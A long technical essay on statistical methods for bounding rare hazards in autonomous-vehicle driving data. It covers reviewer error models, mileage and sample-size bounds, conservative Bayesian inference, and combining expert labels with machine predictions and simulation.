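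The emergency-braking study by Betschinske and Peters included a small test of its labellers. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, an error that a computer could detect. The three labellers were told to flag such problems, but each flagged only between 50% and 97% of these events. The best labeller must have missed just one, and the other two missed it as well. If their errors were independent, the other two would both miss that event at most a quarter of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, and it could be chance.

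A developer can make reviewers' errors less similar by giving them different information. One could watch the video while another examines radar data or an overhead reconstruction. Incident reports may also reveal hazards that the recordings don't show. Reviewers from the same team who have had the same training and watch the same video are likely to agree more often, but also to overlook the same things.

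### The Dawid–Skene model

When several people label each clip, a majority vote treats them as equally reliable. The statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model in 1979 that estimates each person's reliability without knowing the correct labels. For hazard labels it works like this:

1. Start with a rough guess about which clips are hazardous, such as the majority vote.
2. Use these guesses to estimate the hazard rate and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity.
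3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each clip is hazardous.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results stop changing.

Accounting for reviewers' error rates can give a very different result from a majority vote. Suppose one clip in 1,000 is hazardous and two of three reviewers flag a clip. If all three reviewers catch 80% of hazardous clips and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones, the probability that the clip is hazardous is about 99%. If the two who flagged it each wrongly flag 2% of harmless clips instead, the probability is only 24%. A majority vote would call the clip hazardous in both cases.

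The model assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent given the true label, and three reviewers are too few to test this. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and the hazard rate), so it can fit the data well even when the reviewers tend to miss the same hazards. If all three label a clip with a hidden hazard harmless, the model will give it a probability near 1 of being harmless.

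Rare hazards are a further difficulty because a sample with six hazards contains very little information about any reviewer's sensitivity. Planted hazards can help, since their true labels are known. The model also assumes that each clip has one correct label. If one reviewer defines hazards more broadly than the others, the model will treat the extra flags as errors, although the broader definition may suit the safety claim better. The same problems arise when some labels come from machines.

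### Settling disagreements

In adjudication, people resolve disagreements by looking at the clip again. Tang and colleagues did this for all 380 images on which their annotators differed. They considered each possible driving response separately, taking into account the available space and surrounding traffic. At Virginia Tech, a senior reviewer checks every annotation of a safety-critical event, and a manager can decide if the two reviewers can't agree.

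Adjudication takes little work when hazards are rare. If two reviewers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% independently label 3,000 clips, they will disagree on about six harmless clips and a third of the hazards. An adjudicator who is always right would raise the combined sensitivity to 96% if the reviewers' errors are independent. But the adjudicator never sees the hazards that both reviewers labelled harmless, so adjudication can't correct those errors.

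Agreement after discussion is not evidence that the labels are correct, because people can give way to a confident or senior colleague. The SHRP 2 crash coders initially agreed on the full list of factors in 24% of cases, and after weekly case reviews the study team agreed on 100%. The reviews may well have improved the labels, but developers should also keep the original independent labels, which they need to measure agreement or use capture–recapture.

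Some disagreements will remain because the definition of the hazard is unclear. A developer shouldn't choose a narrower definition after seeing which clips it would exclude. If experts agree that five of nine flagged clips are hazards but can't settle the other four, the developer can report two upper bounds, 0.35% with five hazards and 0.52% with nine, before any correction for missed hazards. A developer making a cautious safety claim would use the higher figure.

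## Hazards too rare to appear in the sample

Even perfect labels don't help with a hazard that no expert sees. If ten of the million clips are hazardous, a random draw of 3,000 will miss all ten 97% of the time. A developer with a strict target therefore needs far more reviews or another kind of evidence.

### How review effort grows

To rule out $M$ or more hazards in a pool of $N$ clips at 95% confidence, experts must review a random sample of about

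$$n \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/M}\right)$$

clips and find no hazard in any of them. For the million clips, this gives:

| Hazards to rule out | Share of the pool | Clean reviews needed | Expert time at one minute per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.1% | 2,990 | 50 hours |
| 100 or more | 0.01% | 29,500 | 490 hours |
| 10 or more | 0.001% | 259,000 | 2.7 working years |
| 1 or more | 0.0001% | 950,000 | 9.9 working years |

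A target ten times stricter takes roughly ten times as many reviews, until the sample becomes a large part of the pool. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 reviews. Here 259,000 are enough, but only because they would cover a quarter of the pool. That reduction doesn't apply to a claim about future driving, which still needs 300,000 clean scenarios.

A larger sample is also less likely to contain no hazards. Even if the pool had only three hazards, well below a limit of ten, a sample of 259,000 clips would contain at least one of them 59% of the time.

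### Proof by mileage

Fatal crashes are far rarer than any hazard in these examples. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. They used the same calculation as for a clean sample, with miles in place of clips.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to do that. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety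 against fatal crashes before cars go on sale, although a few million miles could be enough for injuries.

The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is close to the 275 million. That distance would support the claim about deaths only if nobody had died, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. Waymo's cars drove most of those miles after the service opened, so the miles couldn't have helped the company decide whether to open it. More common outcomes are easier to measure, and Waymo's own analysis found 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than for human drivers.

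The same factor of three explains why Topan and colleagues need 60,000 error-free hours for a target of one failure in 20,000 hours. The million clips add up to 5,600 hours. If a vehicle had driven all of them without a failure, the developer could claim only that it fails at most once in about 1,850 hours.

Deaths are easy to notice, but testing whether a car's perception software makes dangerous mistakes also requires labelled camera frames. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated how many. They started with German traffic in 2019, which had about one death per 250 million kilometres, and counted one frame every 10 metres. They then multiplied by three for 95% confidence, by ten because people expect machines to be safer than humans, and by two because perception errors should account for only half of the acceptable deaths.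 The result was 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. They acknowledge that several of these factors are guesses, but this was their most favourable case.

### Splitting a rare failure into parts

A developer can sometimes avoid waiting for a rare event by measuring its more common components. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, give the example of a car that must stop for objects lying on the road. The target is less than one collision per 100,000 km, and testing this directly would take 300,000 km without a collision. Instead, the developer could show that the car meets less than one object per 100 km and that it fails to detect an object in time less than once per 1,000 objects.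 Multiplying the two limits gives the target.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the detection test needs about 3,700 encounters without a miss. Meeting that many on the road would take about 370,000 km of driving, more than the direct test needs. The method therefore saves driving only if the developer can stage the encounters, and the staged objects must be at least as hard to detect as real ones.

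Vaicenavicius and colleagues don't multiply the miss rates of successive camera frames, because a system that misses an object in one frame may well miss it in the next. The same caution applies to separate perception systems. Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks on simple image tasks using different data and designs, and the errors of even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.6. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both fail in one case in 100 million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, and that correlation holds at such low failure rates, both fail in about six cases in 100,000, compared with ten in 100,000 for either one alone.

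### Reviewing where the risk score is high

The usual way to find rare hazards is to review more of the clips with high risk scores. Suppose that 100 of the million clips are hazardous and that a good score flags 10,000 clips, including 90 of the hazards. Experts review every flagged clip and find all 90. The other ten hazards are among the 990,000 unflagged clips.

To check what the score missed, the experts also review 3,000 random clips from the 990,000 unflagged ones. A sample of this size contains no hazards 97% of the time, but from such a sample the experts can conclude only that fewer than about 990 hazards remain among the unflagged clips. If they had skipped the flagged clips and found no hazards in 3,000 random clips from the whole pool, they could have concluded that it held fewer than about 1,000. Reviewing the 10,000 flagged clips found 90 hazards for the engineers to fix but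 hardly changed the limit on how many could remain.

If the experts had instead reviewed 13,000 clips drawn uniformly from the pool, they would most likely have found only one or two hazards. If they had found one, the upper bound would be about 360, much lower than 990.

A weighted estimate has the same weakness. Each unflagged clip in the sample represents 330 clips, so the estimated total is 90 hazards in 97% of draws and 420 in nearly all the others. These estimates average 100, the true total, but a developer draws only one sample and will usually get an estimate that omits every hazard the score missed.

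Reviewing more unflagged clips would lower the limit. For example, excluding 100 or more remaining hazards would take about 29,200 reviews that found no hazards. Another option is to measure what share of hazards the score flags, using hazards found without it. If incident reports led to 30 known hazards and the score flagged 27 of them, it probably flags more than 76% of hazards like these. Since it flagged 90 hazards in the pool, no more than about 30 others should remain.

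That limit is far below 990, but it holds only if the known hazards are no easier to recognise than the rest. The same condition applies to planted hazards.

Gottschalk and colleagues considered leaving apparently harmless frames unlabelled, which would have greatly reduced their labelling costs. They decided against it because fatal accidents involving automated driving have begun in situations that people would have considered harmless, and nobody had shown how to separate hazardous from harmless frames reliably. A discriminator wouldn't solve this problem, because such rare hazards barely affect its accuracy.

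### Kinds of hazard that nobody has listed

Some hazards are missing from the sample because they are rare instances of something familiar, such as a child running out from behind a parked van in a snowstorm. Engineers can search the pool for similar scenes, stage one on a test track with a dummy, or simulate thousands of variations.

Other hazards are of a kind nobody has thought of. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) describes incidents in which automated vehicles drove over downed power lines and a pressurised water hose that emergency crews had laid across the road. It is also unclear how current systems would respond to a dump truck approaching a bridge with its bucket raised. Nobody can search for such a hazard or design a test for it until somebody has listed it. A risk score trained on known hazards may not flag it, and a reviewer who follows written instructions may label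 it harmless.

The bound from a random sample still covers unlisted hazards if the reviewers would recognise them, but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from still-unknown kinds of hazard.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The number of kinds of hazard that experts have seen exactly once helps to estimate how often new kinds will appear. I. J. Good, a statistician, published this method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds that appear once in a random sample of $n$ scenarios, the share of future scenarios that will contain a kind not yet seen is roughly

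$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose experts review 10,000 scenarios chosen at random from a pool of a million, and find 12 kinds of hazard exactly once each. The estimated share of unreviewed scenarios that contain a new kind of hazard is then 12/10,000, or 0.12%, which is about 1,200 scenarios.

We can see why this works by removing one scenario from the sample and checking whether its kind of hazard appears among the other 9,999. If that kind appeared only once in the sample, the removed scenario would have surprised someone who had seen all the others. This is true of 12 of the 10,000 scenarios. The next scenario comes from the same distribution, so its chance of being a surprise is also about 12 in 10,000.

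The estimate doesn't show how many kinds of hazard are still unseen. The 0.12% could consist of 36 kinds that each occur once in 30,000 scenarios, or 1,200 kinds that each occur once in a million. A few more years of review would find nearly all of the 36 but leave most of the 1,200 unknown. The estimate also leaves out severity, so a plastic bag on the road counts as much as a collapsed bridge.

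The estimate depends on how finely experts divide hazards into kinds. If they treat a cyclist emerging from behind a van and one emerging from behind a bus as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The developer should therefore fix the categories before the review. Chance also matters because only 12 kinds appeared once, and another sample could easily have contained 8 or 16.

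Like the upper bound, the estimate needs a random sample and applies only to the driving the sample came from. Several clips of one event can make the estimate too low, because a strange object that appears in three consecutive clips counts as a kind that experts have seen three times. In the running example, the experts found no hazards, so the estimate is zero. New kinds may still exist, so the 0.1% upper bound is more informative.

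### Structured hazard catalogues

Engineers can also look for unlisted hazards by thinking systematically about what could go wrong. Czarnecki's GOBI method starts with a detailed list of things in the road environment, including cargo, traffic lights, trailers, weather and public events. It combines each with "guidewords" such as "unsecured", "malfunctioning", "illegal" and "exploding". Combining "exploding" with "manhole" suggests a hazard that a test driver might never encounter, but public recordings show that it happens. People discard combinations that make no sense and analyse the causes and effects of the rest.

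Analysts also work in the opposite direction, searching public videos from dashcams, phones and roadside cameras for hazards that aren't in the catalogue. When they find one, they add the new object or guideword and try further combinations. The catalogue now has more than 300 hazardous conditions, illustrated by over 1,000 recordings. People mostly share footage of unusual events, and this bias helps analysts find rare hazards. By comparison, even long studies of everyday driving often record only dozens of crashes or serious near-crashes.

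The same bias makes the catalogue useless for estimating how often these hazards occur. Ten videos of manhole explosions and one of a badly placed road sign don't show that explosions are ten times as common, since few people would upload a video of the sign. The number of entries also doesn't show how complete the catalogue is, and Czarnecki acknowledges that it may never be possible to list every hazard in advance.

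A catalogue can still make a review more reliable. The developer can use it to write the experts' instructions, search the pool for the cases it lists and plant difficult examples among the clips. It can also supply ideas for simulation. Topan and colleagues propose changing real recordings to create rare cases, for example by shifting the timing of crossing traffic or adding a vehicle that blocks the view. They use real driving for statistical claims and altered recordings for foreseeable cases the sample is unlikely to contain.

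### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before reviewing any clips, a developer usually has some reason to think that hazards are rare, such as results from earlier fleets. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge in a "prior", which assigns a probability to every possible hazard rate and is updated after each observation. But when the data contain few or no hazards, the result depends heavily on the prior, and an exact probability for every possible rate is hard to defend.

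Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is at most $\epsilon$". Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim given the data, and reports that confidence.

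Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most $p$, which is higher than $\epsilon$, and that $\theta$ is the prior confidence in $\epsilon$. If the data contain no hazards, the worst prior puts all of $\theta$ on the rate $\epsilon$ itself, the highest rate that fits the belief. It puts the rest just above $p$, where the claim is false but only barely, so a clean sample is as likely as it can be. After $n$ clean observations, the confidence in the claim is

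$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In the running example, suppose the developer wants to claim a hazard rate of at most one in 10,000, and earlier pools from the same routes justify 80% confidence that the rate is at most one in 100,000. The 3,000 clean reviews raise confidence in the claim only from 80% to 84%. Reaching 95% would take about 17,300 clean reviews, compared with 30,000 without the prior belief, but the result is only as reliable as the initial 80% confidence.

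The method can't support any claim stricter than $\epsilon$, however many clean clips the experts review. The developer has stated no belief about rates below one in 100,000, so the worst case always puts the rate at exactly that value. To make a stricter claim, the developer needs a further belief that they can defend.

Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different question leads to unjustified optimism. The worst prior for the claim above implies an expected rate of 24 hazards per million clips after the 3,000 clean reviews. But 80% confidence in $\epsilon$ allows the remaining 20% of the probability to sit at a much higher rate, and the worst prior for the expected rate itself gives about 38 per million.

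Missing detail in the data can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study records that count a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. They find that even a deliberately cautious analysis of such records can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

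### How much prior confidence can replace data

The required amount of driving depends strongly on the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues apply their method to the question of whether automated cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The prior belief is that the cars are 100 times safer than that. They calculate the distances for 10% and 90% prior confidence, and the other rows follow from the same formula:

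| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence, the test distance required is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. With 90% prior confidence, the cars need a quarter of that distance, and with 95% they need no test driving. The main question is therefore whether anyone can justify such high confidence before the cars have driven.

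Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later turned out to have no safety faults. They also point out that a car can have a simple backup system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods. This gives reasonable confidence in a system that only has to bring the car to a safe stop, but less confidence in the whole vehicle, because the backup also has to recognise when to act.

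Lorenzo Strigini, one of the researchers behind the method, is cautious about prior confidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that driving alone takes too long to demonstrate safety. He cites a 1993 paper in which he and Bev Littlewood considered a claimed accident probability of one in a billion per hour for commercial aircraft. They found that the limited flying before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had, and they did not find the other evidence for that confidence convincing either. Strigini concludes that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence before it.

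Peter Popov, who works at the same university, objects to the method itself. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) compares conservative Bayesian inference with a model that estimates how often each driving condition occurs and the accident rate in each. In an example with 500 miles and no accidents, conservative Bayesian inference was slightly more optimistic than this model. With two accidents, it was so pessimistic that Popov considered it of little practical use.

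In Zhao and colleagues' example, a developer with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet their safety goal would need about 186 million miles without a death to claim a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles. With one death, the developer would need 3.9 billion miles. The increase is so large because the prior allows for the possibility that cars meeting the goal almost never cause a death, in which case a single death is strong evidence that these cars do not meet it. A developer could reduce this effect by justifying a higher minimum death rate, for example with statistics on tyre failures.

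Popov's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a model with one overall accident rate treats all miles alike, so it can't account for a fleet starting to drive more often in heavy rain, where it has little experience. In Popov's model, the predicted accident rate can rise after such a change even if no accident has happened. But that model requires a complete prior for every driving condition, which is the kind of assumption conservative Bayesian inference tries to avoid.

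Prior confidence also has to carry over when the driving changes. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a developer who is 99% confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80% confidence, the developer needs about 170 million, more than the first city required. The developer had a strong belief about the death rate in the first city but only a comparison for the second.

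Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones for the claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

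## Combining expert labels with machine predictions

A model can label every clip in the pool, which experts can't. Its labels contain errors, so a developer can't just count the clips it marks as hazardous. But if experts review a random sample of the same clips, the developer can use their labels to estimate how often the model is wrong and in which direction, and correct the count.

### Prediction-powered inference

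Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for this correction. The developer averages the model's predictions over the whole pool, then subtracts the average gap between prediction and expert label in a random reviewed sample. If $f_i$ is 1 when the model marks clip $i$ as hazardous and 0 otherwise, the estimated hazard rate is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(f_i - y_i),$$

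where $N$ is the size of the pool, $S$ the random sample of $n$ clips and $y_i$ the expert label. Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

Suppose that the pool contains more hazards than in the running example, and that a model marks 5,000 of the million clips as hazards, or 0.5%. Experts review 3,000 random clips, including 15 that the model marked. They judge 14 of those 15 to be hazards and find 4 more that the model missed, for a total of 18. The model's count was therefore 3 too low in 3,000 clips, or 0.1%, so the corrected estimate is 0.6%.

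The experts found 18 hazards in total, which gives 0.6% without any model. What the model adds is precision. With expert labels alone, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.006 \times 0.994}{3{,}000}} \approx 0.14 \text{ percentage points.}$$

With the model, only the five disagreements add to the uncertainty, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5/3{,}000}{3{,}000}} \approx 0.075 \text{ percentage points.}$$

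The 95% interval narrows from 0.32–0.88% to 0.45–0.75%. To reach that precision without the model, experts would have to review about 10,700 clips.

### Why the estimate survives a poor model

Over many random draws, the average correction equals the model's average prediction minus the true hazard rate. Subtracting this average correction from the model's average prediction leaves the true hazard rate, whatever the model predicted. If the model marks ten times too many clips, the correction is larger, but the estimate is still right on average.

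A poor model makes the estimate less precise. A model that marked one clip in ten at random would disagree with the experts on about 10% of the sample, and the standard error would be 0.57 percentage points, four times as large as without a model.

The developer can prevent this by giving the model less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies the method to comparisons of machine-translation systems and multiplies each prediction by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 0 leaves only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, and with the best weight it is never less precise than human labels alone. When the pool is much larger than the sample, the share of labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between predictions and labels. In the example, the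 correlation is 0.85, so the model saves about 72% of the reviews. However, the developer has to estimate the best weight from the sample, and 18 hazards provide little data for that.

Skipping the correction is much riskier than using a poor model. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with broadcast video frames, intervals based on predictions alone contained the true value only about 20% of the time.

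### When the sample shows no disagreement

The usual interval relies on a normal approximation, and its width depends on the disagreements in the sample. If there are none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

Suppose the model marks 50 of the million clips as hazardous. Experts review 3,000 random clips, none of which the model marked, and find them all harmless. The formula then gives an estimate of 50 hazards with no margin of error. But the sample is also consistent, at the 5% level, with the model having missed up to 996 hazards.

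If the model raises no false alarms but misses 100 hazards, 74% of random samples contain none of the 100. Each of those samples produces a zero-width interval around the wrong number, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value at most 26% of the time.

An exact bound avoids the problem. The hazard rate can't exceed the share of clips that the model marks plus the share that are hazardous but unmarked. The developer can bound the second share from a random sample, like any other rate. With no missed hazards in 3,000 reviews, that share is below 0.1%. In the example with 50 marked clips, the total could be as high as 1,046. Without the model, the bound would be 996, so the model doesn't help here.

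Machine predictions help when they account for many hazards. In the earlier example, with 4 missed hazards in the sample, this bound is about 0.80%, compared with an exact bound of 0.89% from the 18 expert-labelled hazards alone. The normal approximation would give 0.72%, which means much of the apparent gain came from the approximation.

Other bounds are also valid at any sample size, but they differ greatly in width. Hoeffding's inequality requires only the range of the data, but with 3,000 labels it adds a margin of 2.2 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful for rare hazards. Betting-based bounds, such as those of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, are much tighter when disagreements are rare. In these methods, each label is a bet against the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and the hypothesis is rejected once the winnings reach 20 times the stake. Angelopoulos and colleagues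 also provide versions of their method that don't need the normal approximation.

### Letting the model choose what experts review

Active inference also uses the model to decide which clips experts should label. It gives clips a higher chance of review when the model is uncertain about them, and then weights each correction by one over that chance:

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + (y_i - f_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right).$$

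Here the prediction $f_i$ can be a probability instead of a yes or no, $\pi_i$ is the inclusion probability, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if experts review the clip and 0 otherwise. Unlike ordinary active learning, active inference keeps the inclusion probabilities known and above zero, so it can correct for how clips are selected for review.

An earlier version of active inference goes through the items in a fixed order and decides whether to label each one. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, instead choose the next item from all those still unlabelled, and can retrain the model after each label. They prove that the estimate is right on average for any number of labels, but the confidence interval relies on a normal approximation.

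They tested the method on eight datasets, including one of credit-card transactions that resembles the driving problem. Only 223 of its 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, or about 0.16%. With a budget of 2.5% of the labels, nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate this often:

| Method | Share of intervals containing the true rate |
|---|---|
| Pro-active inference | 64.6% |
| Active inference in a fixed order | 82.0% |
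| Prediction-powered active testing, a related method | 63.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference with a uniform sample | 92.1% |
| Uniform sample without a model | 92.1% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that the initial model's confident mistakes made the problem worse. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the sampling rule could give them a low chance of review. When a sample misses all 39, the estimate and its standard error are both too low, which makes the interval narrow and centred too low. Including even one raises both sharply. Even a uniform sample would contain only about 5.6 frauds on average, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

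On the other seven datasets, coverage was close to 95%. Pro-active inference was more precise than uniform sampling on five of them and less precise on two, so letting a model choose what to label doesn't always improve precision, even when the intervals are valid. Retraining after each label helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On three datasets where the first update tended to make the predictions worse, the method became more precise when the researchers stopped updating the model.

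If the developer in the driving example follows Wu and colleagues, half of the review probability is assigned uniformly and half by the model's uncertainty. A hazard that the model is certain is harmless then has a 0.15% chance of review, half the chance it would have in a uniform draw of 3,000 clips. If experts find no missed hazards, a conservative upper bound based on this lowest probability is still about 2,000 missed hazards, compared with about 1,000 after a uniform draw.

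### Finding a promised share of the hazards

Sometimes the developer wants a list of hazardous clips instead of a rate. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (Kang, Gan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, SUPG, for producing such a list with a stated recall. In one of its examples, from automated driving, a labelling service has missed some pedestrians, and an analyst wants to find at least a given share of the affected frames. A detector looks for pedestrians in every frame, and its confidence in the unlabelled ones becomes the frame's score.

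The user chooses a recall target, a confidence level and a number of expert reviews. SUPG then works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample, with higher-scoring frames more likely to be in it.
2. Have experts label the sample.
3. Estimate how low the score threshold must be to reach the target recall, with a margin for sampling error.
4. Return every frame above the threshold, plus any positive frames found in the sample.

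For the first step, Kang and colleagues use the square root of the score, because sampling in proportion to the score itself relies too heavily on the model's confidence. They also mix in 10% uniform sampling in case the scores are wrong. If experts reviewed 3,000 of the million clips, a hazard with a score of zero would have only about a 0.03% chance of being reviewed. If they found no such hazards, about 10,000 could still remain.

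The margin in the third step uses a normal approximation. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) show how this can fail in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*. They took 50,000 images, about 0.1% positive, and relabelled 100 of the negatives as positive, for example those with the lowest scores. SUPG missed its target in more than 75% of runs, although the permitted failure rate was 10%. Driving hazards with low model scores would cause the same problem.

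Their own method, BARGAIN, uses betting-based tests that are valid for small samples. But the BARGAIN paper also proves that any method that is more likely to sample high-scoring items and guarantees its recall on every possible dataset must have low precision when positives are rare. On the original 50,000 images, the version with the full guarantee had a precision of 0.1%, no better than returning every image. A relaxed version reached 97.8%, but it guarantees recall only where positives are reasonably common among items with similar scores. It can miss isolated positives with low scores, which may be the most important ones to find in a safety review.

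LOTUS, a system for filtering text, also uses a cascade based on SUPG, according to *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026). LOTUS accepts or rejects documents when a small model is confident and sends the rest to a larger one. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four such systems on ten text collections, with a target of 95% accuracy and a permitted failure rate of 5%. LOTUS met the target in 98.2% of runs overall, but its failures were concentrated in a collection of long legal documents. BARGAIN was the most reliable, but it used the larger model more often. A third system, ScaleDoc, met the target reliably on only four collections.

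That comparison is weak evidence about driving. The "correct" answers came from the larger language model, so the systems had to agree with another machine rather than an expert. A system can also meet a target for overall accuracy and still miss rare hazards.

### Probably approximately correct labels

A developer may also want a label for every clip, for instance to build a test set. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) combines expert and machine labels so that, with a chosen confidence, the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is at most $\epsilon$. The method treats the dataset as fixed, so it needs no assumption about how the data arose. The only randomness is in the choice of clips for expert review.

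A model gives each clip a label and an uncertainty score. Experts then label a random sample, which shows how many errors the model makes below each level of uncertainty. The developer accepts machine labels in order of increasing uncertainty until the upper bound on errors, as a share of the whole dataset, would exceed $\epsilon$. Experts label the remaining clips. Because the number of errors can only rise as the developer accepts more machine labels, the developer can compare many uncertainty thresholds without correcting for multiple tests.

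The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor. If the model is often wrong when it is confident, the sample will usually reveal this, and experts will have to label more clips. But the guarantee depends on the bound. Candès and colleagues offer a betting-based bound and a normal approximation, and the normal approximation has the weakness described above. If the sample contains no errors, the approximation gives an upper bound of zero at every threshold, and the procedure accepts every machine label.

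As with other limits on overall error, the procedure could meet this limit while labelling every rare hazard harmless. The method allows other measures of error, so the developer could count only missed hazards. $\epsilon$ would then directly limit the number missed, but a strict limit would again need a very large random sample.

### Sim2Val

The same kind of correction works with simulations in place of predictions and real drives in place of expert labels. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a study from NVIDIA, measure how a vehicle behaves on a set of real drives and simulate the same drives. They then add many simulated drives that have no real counterpart. If $F$ is the real measurement and $G$ the simulated one, the estimated average is

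$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i - \beta G_i) + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j,$$

with $n$ pairs, $k$ extra simulations $G'_j$ and a weight $\beta$. With the best weight, its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and simulated results. More simulations help, but the correlation limits how much.

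Luo and colleagues applied this method to the closest distance between the automated vehicle and another vehicle at intersections. They had 138 pairs of real and simulated episodes, whose results had a correlation of 0.995, and 781 extra simulated episodes. The simulations reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%. Without them, the team would have needed 807 real episodes to get an equally narrow interval.

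How many real tests simulation saves depends on the simulator. In a test with a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated results was only 0.07, and simulation saved almost no real tests. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a model that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, which cut the number of real tests needed from 200 to 145.

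The driving result is impressive, but closest distance is an easy quantity to estimate because every episode has one, so all 138 pairs help to show how well the simulator matches reality. If none of the 138 real episodes contains a collision, however, the real measurement is zero every time, and the formula gives a collision rate of zero with no margin of error. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages and may not capture rare, severe outcomes. They also assume that all drives, real and simulated, come from the driving the vehicle will actually do, but acknowledge that developers often collect too many interesting cases.

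### What the correction needs

| Method | What it provides | What it needs | Main problem with rare hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | An interval for the hazard rate | Expert labels on a random sample | The usual interval vanishes if the sample shows no disagreement |
| Active inference | An interval for the hazard rate | Expert labels drawn with known, non-zero probabilities | Experts may not see the model's confident misses |
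| SUPG and its successors | A list with a stated share of the hazards | Expert labels on a random sample weighted by score | Too few known hazards to set the threshold |
| Probably approximately correct labels | A fully labelled dataset with limited error | Expert labels on a random sample and on all uncertain clips | A small total error can include every hazard |
| Sim2Val | An interval for the average of a driving measure | Paired real and simulated drives from the intended driving | Real drives may contain no failures |

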